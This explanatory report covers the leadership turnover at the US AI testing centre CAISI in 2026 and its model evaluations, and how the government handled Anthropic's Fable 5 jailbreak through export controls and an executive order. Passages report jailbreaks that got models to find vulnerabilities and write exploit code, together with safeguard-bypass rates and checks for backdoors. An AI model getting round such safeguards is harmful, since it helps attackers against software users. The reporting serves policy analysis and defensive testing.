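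In 2018 he moved to the Energy Department as acting director of ARPA-E, which funds early-stage energy technology. The Senate later confirmed him as director of the department's Office of Science, the country's largest supporter of basic research in the physical sciences, according to MITRE's *Chris Fall*. He oversaw ten of the department's 17 national laboratories. GovCon Wire's *Chris Fall was appointed to the board of directors at CRDF Global* (2024) reports that he also supported research investments in artificial intelligence there.

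Fall left the Energy Department in 2021 and that December joined MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for federal agencies. Martin (2021) reported in *Chris Fall Joins Mitre Labs as Vice President of Applied Sciences* that Fall took charge of about 1,100 people and programmes in quantum computing, synthetic biology, space and materials science. By Hansen's account, he stayed nearly four years, which would put his move to the Commerce Department in late 2025.

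At Commerce, Fall became senior adviser to the deputy secretary, Paul Dabbar. The two had worked together at the Energy Department, where Dabbar was under secretary for science while Fall ran the Office of Science. Commerce probably found a replacement for Burns so quickly partly because Fall was already on its staff and Dabbar knew him.

Fall would have had to rely on his staff more than a researcher from a frontier laboratory, who would have known from experience how developers train these models and where tests of them tend to be misleading. But much of the director's job is negotiating with companies and working with defence and intelligence agencies, and Fall had far more practice at this than Burns. His background was a sensible one for someone who had to take over a small technical office at a few hours' notice.

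### Three months at the centre

On 5 May, less than two weeks after Fall's selection, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the most visible event of his tenure. Edwards (2026) explained in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that government evaluators could test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Fall said the agreements would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

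Fall can't take much credit for the agreements. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Krishnan had helped broker the deal from the White House. Most of that work must have happened before Fall arrived. The same is true of the 40 or more evaluations the centre had completed by then.

The details of the agreements then disappeared from the centre's website. Quartz (2026) wrote that people noticed the removal in May and that nobody explained it publicly. The Next Web attributed the removal to the Commerce Department. It isn't clear whether Fall agreed to it, or whether anyone asked him.

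In June he held technical meetings in Washington. The department was then negotiating with Anthropic over the export controls that had led the company to take down its newest models. Much of the dispute was about how easily users could get around the models' safeguards, which CAISI could test. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), White House officials at first told WIRED they would allow a re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could circumvent the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the department let roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

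According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to a public result from Fall's months in charge, and it comes from the company that stood to gain from it. It also falls well short of the guarantee the White House first wanted, so officials seem to have settled for less. Lutnick made the decision, though the centre's tests may have helped persuade officials.

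There is little else by which to judge Fall as a director. The centre stopped publishing its test results, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. Outsiders may therefore have found it hard to tell whether Fall's work in the last weeks was good or bad.

### The announcement on 20 July

On a Monday, Mitchell reported in The Daily Signal that Fall had resigned, citing two people familiar with the matter. Axios reported the resignation the same day, and both outlets presented the story as an exclusive. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, credited Axios with reporting it first.

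Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, confirmed the resignation to Axios. A second spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, then sent a statement, which Axios added to its article. The statement referred to "Chris's departure" and said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would continue to oversee CAISI and also serve as its acting director. The Daily Signal and Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, received the same statement.

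The sentence contained no reason for the exit and no thanks to Fall, although a department official had thanked Burns in April after a much shorter stay. Johnson wrote that the department provided no further details. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. Fall's last day is also uncertain. Axios wrote on Monday that he "is resigning", while Bennet wrote a day later that he had already left the post.

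### Whether the job was always temporary

The only explanation came from a Commerce official whom Axios did not name. The official said the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary, and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for "the past several weeks". By this account the resignation was more or less expected, although Axios called it abrupt.

The April announcements do not support the first claim. A Commerce spokesperson told Hansen in April that Fall had the "scientific leadership" to keep the United States ahead of other countries in testing frontier models, and a NIST spokesperson also confirmed the appointment. As Hansen reported their statements, neither spokesperson called him an acting or interim director, and the language is what one would expect for a permanent head. By contrast, the department called Raman the acting director in the first sentence it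 released.

Silence in April is weak evidence, though, because the department had just lost a director after four days and had good reason not to announce that the next one was a caretaker. Fall also looked like a caretaker. He was already an adviser at the department, could start at once, and had filled in as head of a federal research agency before. He and Dabbar could easily have agreed privately that he would hold the post until the department found someone else.

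The second claim does not quite fit the dates. Raman took office as NIST director on 30 June, 20 days before the announcement. "Several weeks" overstates that period, unless he started looking at candidates before he took office. If he began the search soon after he arrived, the department was planning to replace Fall before Fall resigned. That would support the official's account of July but would be little evidence of what the department intended in April. The department might have meant to keep Fall and then changed its mind in June, perhaps because a new NIST director wanted to choose his own person.

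Even if both claims are true, they don't explain why Fall left that week, which an official who wanted an orderly handover would have been unlikely to choose. A temporary head normally stays until a successor is ready, but Fall left when there was none, and the department had to give his job to someone who had been running NIST for less than three weeks. The gap also came at a bad time because, according to Johnson, the White House had been giving the centre a larger role in deciding which new models represented a real jump in capability.

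Something else probably determined when Fall resigned. He may have disagreed with the department about the centre's work, had another job in mind, or had enough of this one. The July coverage offers no evidence for any of these explanations. There is also no evidence that he objected to the halt in publishing, which might otherwise explain his departure.

Fall does not appear to have given his own account since. On 13 October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, announced that he had joined as vice president of its Economic Security and Technology Department, which includes its AI centre (CSIS, 2026). The move came 12 weeks after his resignation, about as long as he had spent at CAISI, and is consistent with either a planned or a sudden exit. His silence is slight evidence against a dramatic falling-out, but former officials who may want to return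 to government often keep such disputes private.

The department probably regarded Fall as a stopgap, at least by the time Raman arrived, and Fall probably left sooner than it had planned. The claim that the department meant the appointment to be temporary from the start rests on one unnamed official speaking after the fact.

### Raman as acting director and the search for a successor

NIST (2026) announced on 6 July that the Senate had confirmed Raman as the institute's eighteenth director. Two weeks later he also had Fall's job. He had already been Fall's superior, so the change removed a layer of management without bringing anyone new into the centre.

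As a Senate-confirmed official, Raman could speak for the centre with more authority than Fall had, but he had limited time for it. CAISI's $10 million a year, as reported by ABC News, is a little over half of one per cent of the NIST budget that Raman has to manage, and he was new to both the budget and the agency. An acting director in his position can approve decisions and sign agreements, but he can't spend most of his week on testing AI models.

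No law required the department to end the arrangement quickly. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act usually limits acting service to 210 days, but only in posts that require Senate confirmation, and the CAISI directorship does not. The department gave its own timeline in July, when it told Axios that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks.

It missed that deadline. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was also its acting director. No appointment appears to have followed by early December. By then Raman had been acting director for four and a half months, much longer than Fall held the job.

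In the meantime, the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A serious candidate would want to know whether the next director would answer to Raman or to the president's staff, and the department may not have been able to say. That could have slowed the search, or the administration could have paused it while deciding what it wanted the centre to be. The department has not said publicly what happened to the candidates Raman was reviewing in July.

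## What CAISI does and what the loss of its director changed

CAISI can test a model only if the developer shares it or has already released it, and it cannot block a model that does badly. Most of the testing doesn't need a director. The centre published an evaluation three days after Fall's resignation became public and another in September. The vacancy may have done more harm to CAISI's dealings with companies and the White House, which are much harder to observe.

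### How an evaluation works

Developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude do not publish the trained parameters, so CAISI needs their consent to test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In his June executive order, President Trump asked developers to hand over new models 30 days before release, according to The Next Web, but did not require it.

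The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version with weakened safeguards. When CAISI compared several models' hacking skills in July, for example, it tested the closed American ones with their safeguards disabled.

The centre needs no agreement to test Chinese open-weight models, because it can download the parameters and run the models on rented hardware, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, before the company released the parameters, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the centre could run.

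The centre tests for a fairly narrow set of risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out the centre's tasks under its current name, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also checks models from adversary countries for backdoors, other covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence. The page gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations. The centre's agreements with companies also allow classified testing, in which defence or intelligence agencies presumably play a larger part.

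According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across the government may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also provide for sharing information so that developers can voluntarily improve their products.

By early May 2026, CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations but published only a handful. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on an unreleased model could expose trade secrets or help attackers. But the secrecy also means outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company fixed the problems testers found.

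CAISI sets no mandatory pass mark, so a model cannot formally fail. If the results are worrying, CAISI can tell the developer, alert other agencies or publish a report. The developer can then fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway. In May 2025 remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick said companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and added, "we're not going to regulate it."

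Only an official with separate legal powers can impose anything compulsory, as Lutnick did with export controls in June. Even the commerce secretary has few useful options for a Chinese model whose parameters are already public. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company, notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

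### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, about a week after the department chose Fall. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers the model's capabilities and cost, but not its safeguards. The testers used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five subjects and compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

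| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
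| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | All five subjects | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

On the other two benchmarks, both in mathematics, all four models scored between 92% and 99%.

The testers ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended and checked their setup by reproducing the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. For the hacking and programming tasks, each model ran as an agent, working step by step within the same software and with a fixed limit on how much text it could read and write.

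The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate both how able students are and how hard the questions are. CAISI treats models as the students. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five subjects equally, on a scale where 200 extra points of ability roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

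CAISI then plotted the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The two estimates differ largely because they are based on different tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

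The eight-month lag is best read as a rough average over a particular mix of tasks, because the results varied widely. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics and narrowly in FrontierScience, but was far behind it in hacking and in rewriting programs. CAISI built the benchmarks for both of those skills and has kept PortBench, the program-rewriting test, private. This keeps developers from training models on the answers, but it also keeps outsiders from repeating the measurement. DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in settings.

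DeepSeek did better on cost. Its model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. Depending on the benchmark, it cost from 53% less to 41% more.

CAISI promised a fuller account of its methods. The complete GLM-5.2 assessment, which NIST (2026) published in July, is 21 pages long and has appendices on the benchmarks, set-up and scoring. But TechCrunch reported that the centre had not answered the publication's questions about its methods since 9 July. That silence began 11 days before Fall's resignation became public, so the vacancy cannot have started it. Outsiders have one partial check on the hacking results, because AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with its own tasks and simulated networks.

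### Which work needs a director

Once CAISI has a model, its technical staff can run the benchmarks, analyse the results and draft a report without much help from leadership. They can also write guidance and work with the British institute. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including ones for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents. A volunteer-style wiki is a weak source, but NIST's blog also mentions at least one of these teams.

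The centre is small. NIST's page about it gives no headcount, and the best available budget figure is $10 million a year, reported by the Associated Press. At an illustrative $200,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. A team of that size cannot examine every new model thoroughly, so the choice of what to test matters.

The centre needs a director to make that choice. The director decides whether to test an unreleased American model before a Chinese one that is already spreading, and whether to spend a month on a full assessment or a week on a narrow one. A director also negotiates with companies over access, recruits senior staff and argues the centre's case inside the government.

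As acting director, Raman could do all of this only part-time. The damage from such a vacancy would tend to appear slowly. Tests already under way would continue, but negotiations would take longer, good candidates would go elsewhere and the centre would have less influence over decisions about its own future.

### What observers said about oversight

The Next Web made the clearest argument that Fall's exit mattered. Besides the centre's reliance on companies' goodwill, it pointed to a gap between what companies released and what the government could check, which it said widened with each release. A respected director can help with both problems by keeping companies cooperative and getting the centre more staff. But both problems predated the vacancy, and Fall had not solved them in three months.

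Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, described the turnover as "chaos". That description fits Burns's four-day tenure and the contradictory accounts of Fall's. The centre's output is better evidence of whether the disorder affected its testing.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST by law, according to MeriTalk's report on Fall's exit. A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or to change its purpose, as Lutnick did in 2025 with little more than an announcement. It would not keep a director in the job or by itself require companies to submit their models.

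Senator Budd was worried about the reported order to stop publishing test results, the subject of a letter of 26 June that his office published. If the reports were right, political control was already limiting the centre while Fall was in charge. A permanent director might have argued against such an order but could not have overruled it. The centre's informal reporting to a White House office, which came to light in November, suggests a similar loss of independence.

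The Commerce Department claimed that Fall's job was always temporary, implying that his exit mattered little. The department had an obvious interest in playing down the resignation, but it was mostly right about whether testing would continue.

### Output before and after 20 July

The table compares what the centre made public from 1 May, shortly after Fall took over, through 20 July with what it made public afterwards. It is based mainly on NIST's list of the centre's news as of early December.

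| | 1 May to 20 July | 21 July to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Agreements with AI developers | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | None found |
| Guidance | None found | Practices for responding to incidents; draft on measuring uplift |

The list omits the May agreements, whose details the department had removed from the website, so it may also omit later ones.

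The centre published two evaluations in each period, but the second period was about eight weeks longer. It had probably begun work on Kimi K3 before Fall left, since Moonshot released the model on 16 July and the results came out on 23 July. The GLM-5.3 evaluation is therefore the only published one that clearly belongs to Raman's time. But the pace had also been slow before Fall arrived. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro results followed about five months later.

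Publication delays did not clearly grow either. The centre published its GLM-5.2 results 31 days after Z.ai released the model, and nine days after finishing the assessment. The time from release to publication was 34 days for GLM-5.3 and only seven for Kimi K3.

The Kimi K3 evaluation was quick partly because CAISI and the British institute, which carried it out together, looked only at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the leading American models achieved on an average of 20 tasks.

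The second test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and was designed to have a way in, so completing the attack would not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

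These results are useful, but the report bases its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The earlier GLM-5.2 assessment covered general ability, biology questions and resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent. The Kimi K3 report's narrower scope may be due more to the urgency of hacking risks and the restrictions of Moonshot's hosting than to any shortage of leadership.

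CAISI was still examining important Chinese models two months after it lost its director. On 17 September it published an assessment that ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also found in their own simulated tests that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

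The centre published more guidance after July. In the autumn it published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of models. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, for example in making a weapon. Such documents usually take months to write, so staff may well have started both under Fall.

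"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration now uses instead of "AI". Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA explainer that the agency updated in November 2026, connects the new term to an executive order of 29 September. The switch changed little at CAISI beyond its name. Several of the tasks on its current page match those that ETCentric listed in 2025 almost word for word.

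The record shows the slowdown expected from a vacancy only in new agreements. Before May, the centre had also signed agreements with the General Services Administration, to evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, and with OpenMined, a nonprofit. The list includes no comparable agreements after July. But five of the leading American developers had already signed by then, so Raman may have had less to negotiate.

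CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after Budd's letter and two more evaluations after that, all of Chinese models. These releases don't fully fit the claim, which the Associated Press reported in November, that CAISI had stopped publishing its test results. Any halt may have applied only to American models, or it may have been brief.

A change in how the centre presented American results makes the first explanation more likely. In May, it gave separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, both recent at the time. In the Kimi K3 report, it averaged the scores of the strongest American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, put that average at 76.2% on ExploitBench but could not name the models. The British institute's involvement or a promise of confidentiality to the developers could also explain the change. If the cause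 was a restriction on publishing American results, reports of that restriction date from June, when CAISI still had a director.

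## Who made the decisions on frontier models in mid-2026

CAISI may have lost much of its influence before Fall resigned. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published while he was still in charge, described the centre as safe from closure but "sidelined", with only a peripheral role in the government's main decisions on frontier models that summer. If that is right, his resignation mattered less than it seemed.

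### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

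At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

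Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

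The letter stretched both powers. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or trained parameters. It had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department the authority over remote access that the letter relied on. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended soon afterwards, which removed most of the reason for the suit, so the courts may never rule on that question.

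Lutnick signed the letter, but he was one of several people shaping the response. Transformer cited a Politico list of the officials involved: Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Fall was not on the list, though he had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on what happened.

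This is the best evidence that the centre had been sidelined, because CAISI was well placed to answer the central technical question. The jailbreak's danger depended on whether it gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. Anthropic later ran that comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CAISI could have checked it. None of the reporting suggests that anyone asked it to before the letter went out.

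CAISI had a larger role in lifting the controls, through Fall's technical meetings and its tests of Anthropic's safeguards. The new safeguards included an improved classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

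Lutnick accepted these plans. Mythos received a partial exemption on 26 June, and on 30 June he wrote to Anthropic that it "no longer required" a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI presumably did much of the analysis. But Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the department to restore access, while Baasch argued for terms friendlier to industry. CAISI's tests probably made it easier to reach a decision that more powerful officials already wanted.

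OpenAI avoided a similar order by cooperating early. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model publicly on 9 July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The government appears not to have used any formal legal power, although Anthropic's example must have made the request hard to refuse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described both episodes as "improvised regulation".

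### Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which he had postponed in May, on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Sacks dropped his opposition after the administration cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The full text appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing new models:

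- the Treasury;
- the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

They had to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, and a developer can ask for a determination while the model is in development. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government choose together which partners get early access. Like CAISI's private PortBench test, secret benchmarks are hard to train for, and publishing them might help attackers.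 But secrecy keeps outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

The order does not name CAISI. The three bodies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the system, but the order does not require the NSA director to consult the Commerce Department before designating a model. NIST was also poorly placed to argue its case because it had only an acting director for almost half of the 60 days.

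The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance". Lutnick's claim four weeks later to have approved Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that disclaimer. Legally, however, the disclaimer covers only section 3, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore use export controls to impose such a requirement.

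The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticised this arrangement on 16 June. It asked which of the three agencies that shared the testing would be responsible for it, and who would have the final say if testers and a developer disagreed or the 30 days ran out. It described CISA as "in tatters". The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had kept most of its resources but had lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. The third agency, the Treasury, knew about threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI.

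The criticism that responsibility was unclear was well founded, since even careful readers of the order disagreed about who was in charge. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the NSA as the lead for the benchmarks and the Treasury as the lead for the voluntary framework, though the order assigns both tasks to the same three bodies. The research service also found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. The Brennan Center's point about CISA is partly a prediction, since a depleted agency can still contribute if the NSA does most of the testing.

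The Brennan Center also noted that the Commerce Department, which had only a consultative role under the order, acted before anyone could have set up the new testing process. In June, legal power and a willingness to use it mattered more than the roles the order assigned.

The administration said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important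 technology.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covered only closed models and that companies would be asked to submit versions close to launch. During the review, companies would have to hold the models in high-security environments and limit their own employees' access. A source told Nolan that two of the conditions for coverage, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", were not clearly defined. Smaller developers and makers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

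People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation criticized the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook known only to companies could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work openly. A body like CAISI would suit that role, but according to Nolan, various administration officials would run the reviews rather than any single agency.

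### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a programme, though some reports call it an executive order, perhaps because the White House (2026) announced it as "established in" Order 14409. Section 2(d) of the order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, and the administration launched it on 14 July, about 12 days late. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly policy report, also traces the launch to that section.

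Once AI models can find flaws quickly, several companies may scan the same software and report the same flaws, while its maintainers struggle to keep up. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse was meant to address this by coordinating the scanning, confirming which flaws were real, deciding which were most urgent and helping distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and Anthropic had already promised to join.

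The Treasury houses the programme, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The announcement quoted Bessent, Hegseth, Cairncross and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin. Neither the announcement nor section 2(d) mentions CAISI.

That omission is weaker evidence than it looks that CAISI was sidelined. CAISI measures what models can do, while Gold Eagle helps people repair other software, which is much closer to CISA's existing work. CAISI's knowledge of which models find flaws most reliably might have been useful, but there was no strong reason to put the centre in charge or even name it.

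Gold Eagle also turned out to be smaller than the announcement suggested. On 14 August, a CISA fact sheet described it as a layer that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing platform, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Commentators doubted that the Treasury had the authority to coordinate the work and worried that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. The Congressional Research Service had noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its budget for the next fiscal year.

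### How far CAISI was sidelined

The administration's treatment of CAISI's public reports is better evidence of who made the decisions than Gold Eagle. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause the reports while the administration put Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross and reported that some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The new group had written instructions from the president, while CAISI's role still depended on agreements with companies and on the commerce secretary's wishes.

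Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reached a similar view in *A FINRA for AI?* the day after Fall's resignation, writing that people believed CAISI had lost influence in power struggles over which agencies should lead. The struggle had started before the order. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a contest in May among the Commerce Department, which was building testing partnerships with companies; security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to test models; and aides who favoured industry. The order gave the security officials much of what they wanted.

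Transformer also compared CAISI with Britain's AISI, which has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and the new Claude models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the documents suggest that AISI had a more visible part in testing American models than CAISI did.

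Other evidence suggests that CAISI still had a role. Axios listed Fall's June meetings in its account of who was running AI policy, and Anthropic named CAISI among the offices it had worked with while the administration developed the order. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, predicted that CAISI would have a meaningful role in the new reviews because so much of the government's technical expertise was there. Even Transformer mentioned a report that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary framework. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI played that part.

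The order covers only hacking ability, so it did not change CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons. It also allowed a sensible division of work, with the NSA running classified tests and CAISI running unclassified ones. Senator Budd asked for something like this in his June letter, which praised the NSA's expertise but urged the administration to let the two bodies work together.

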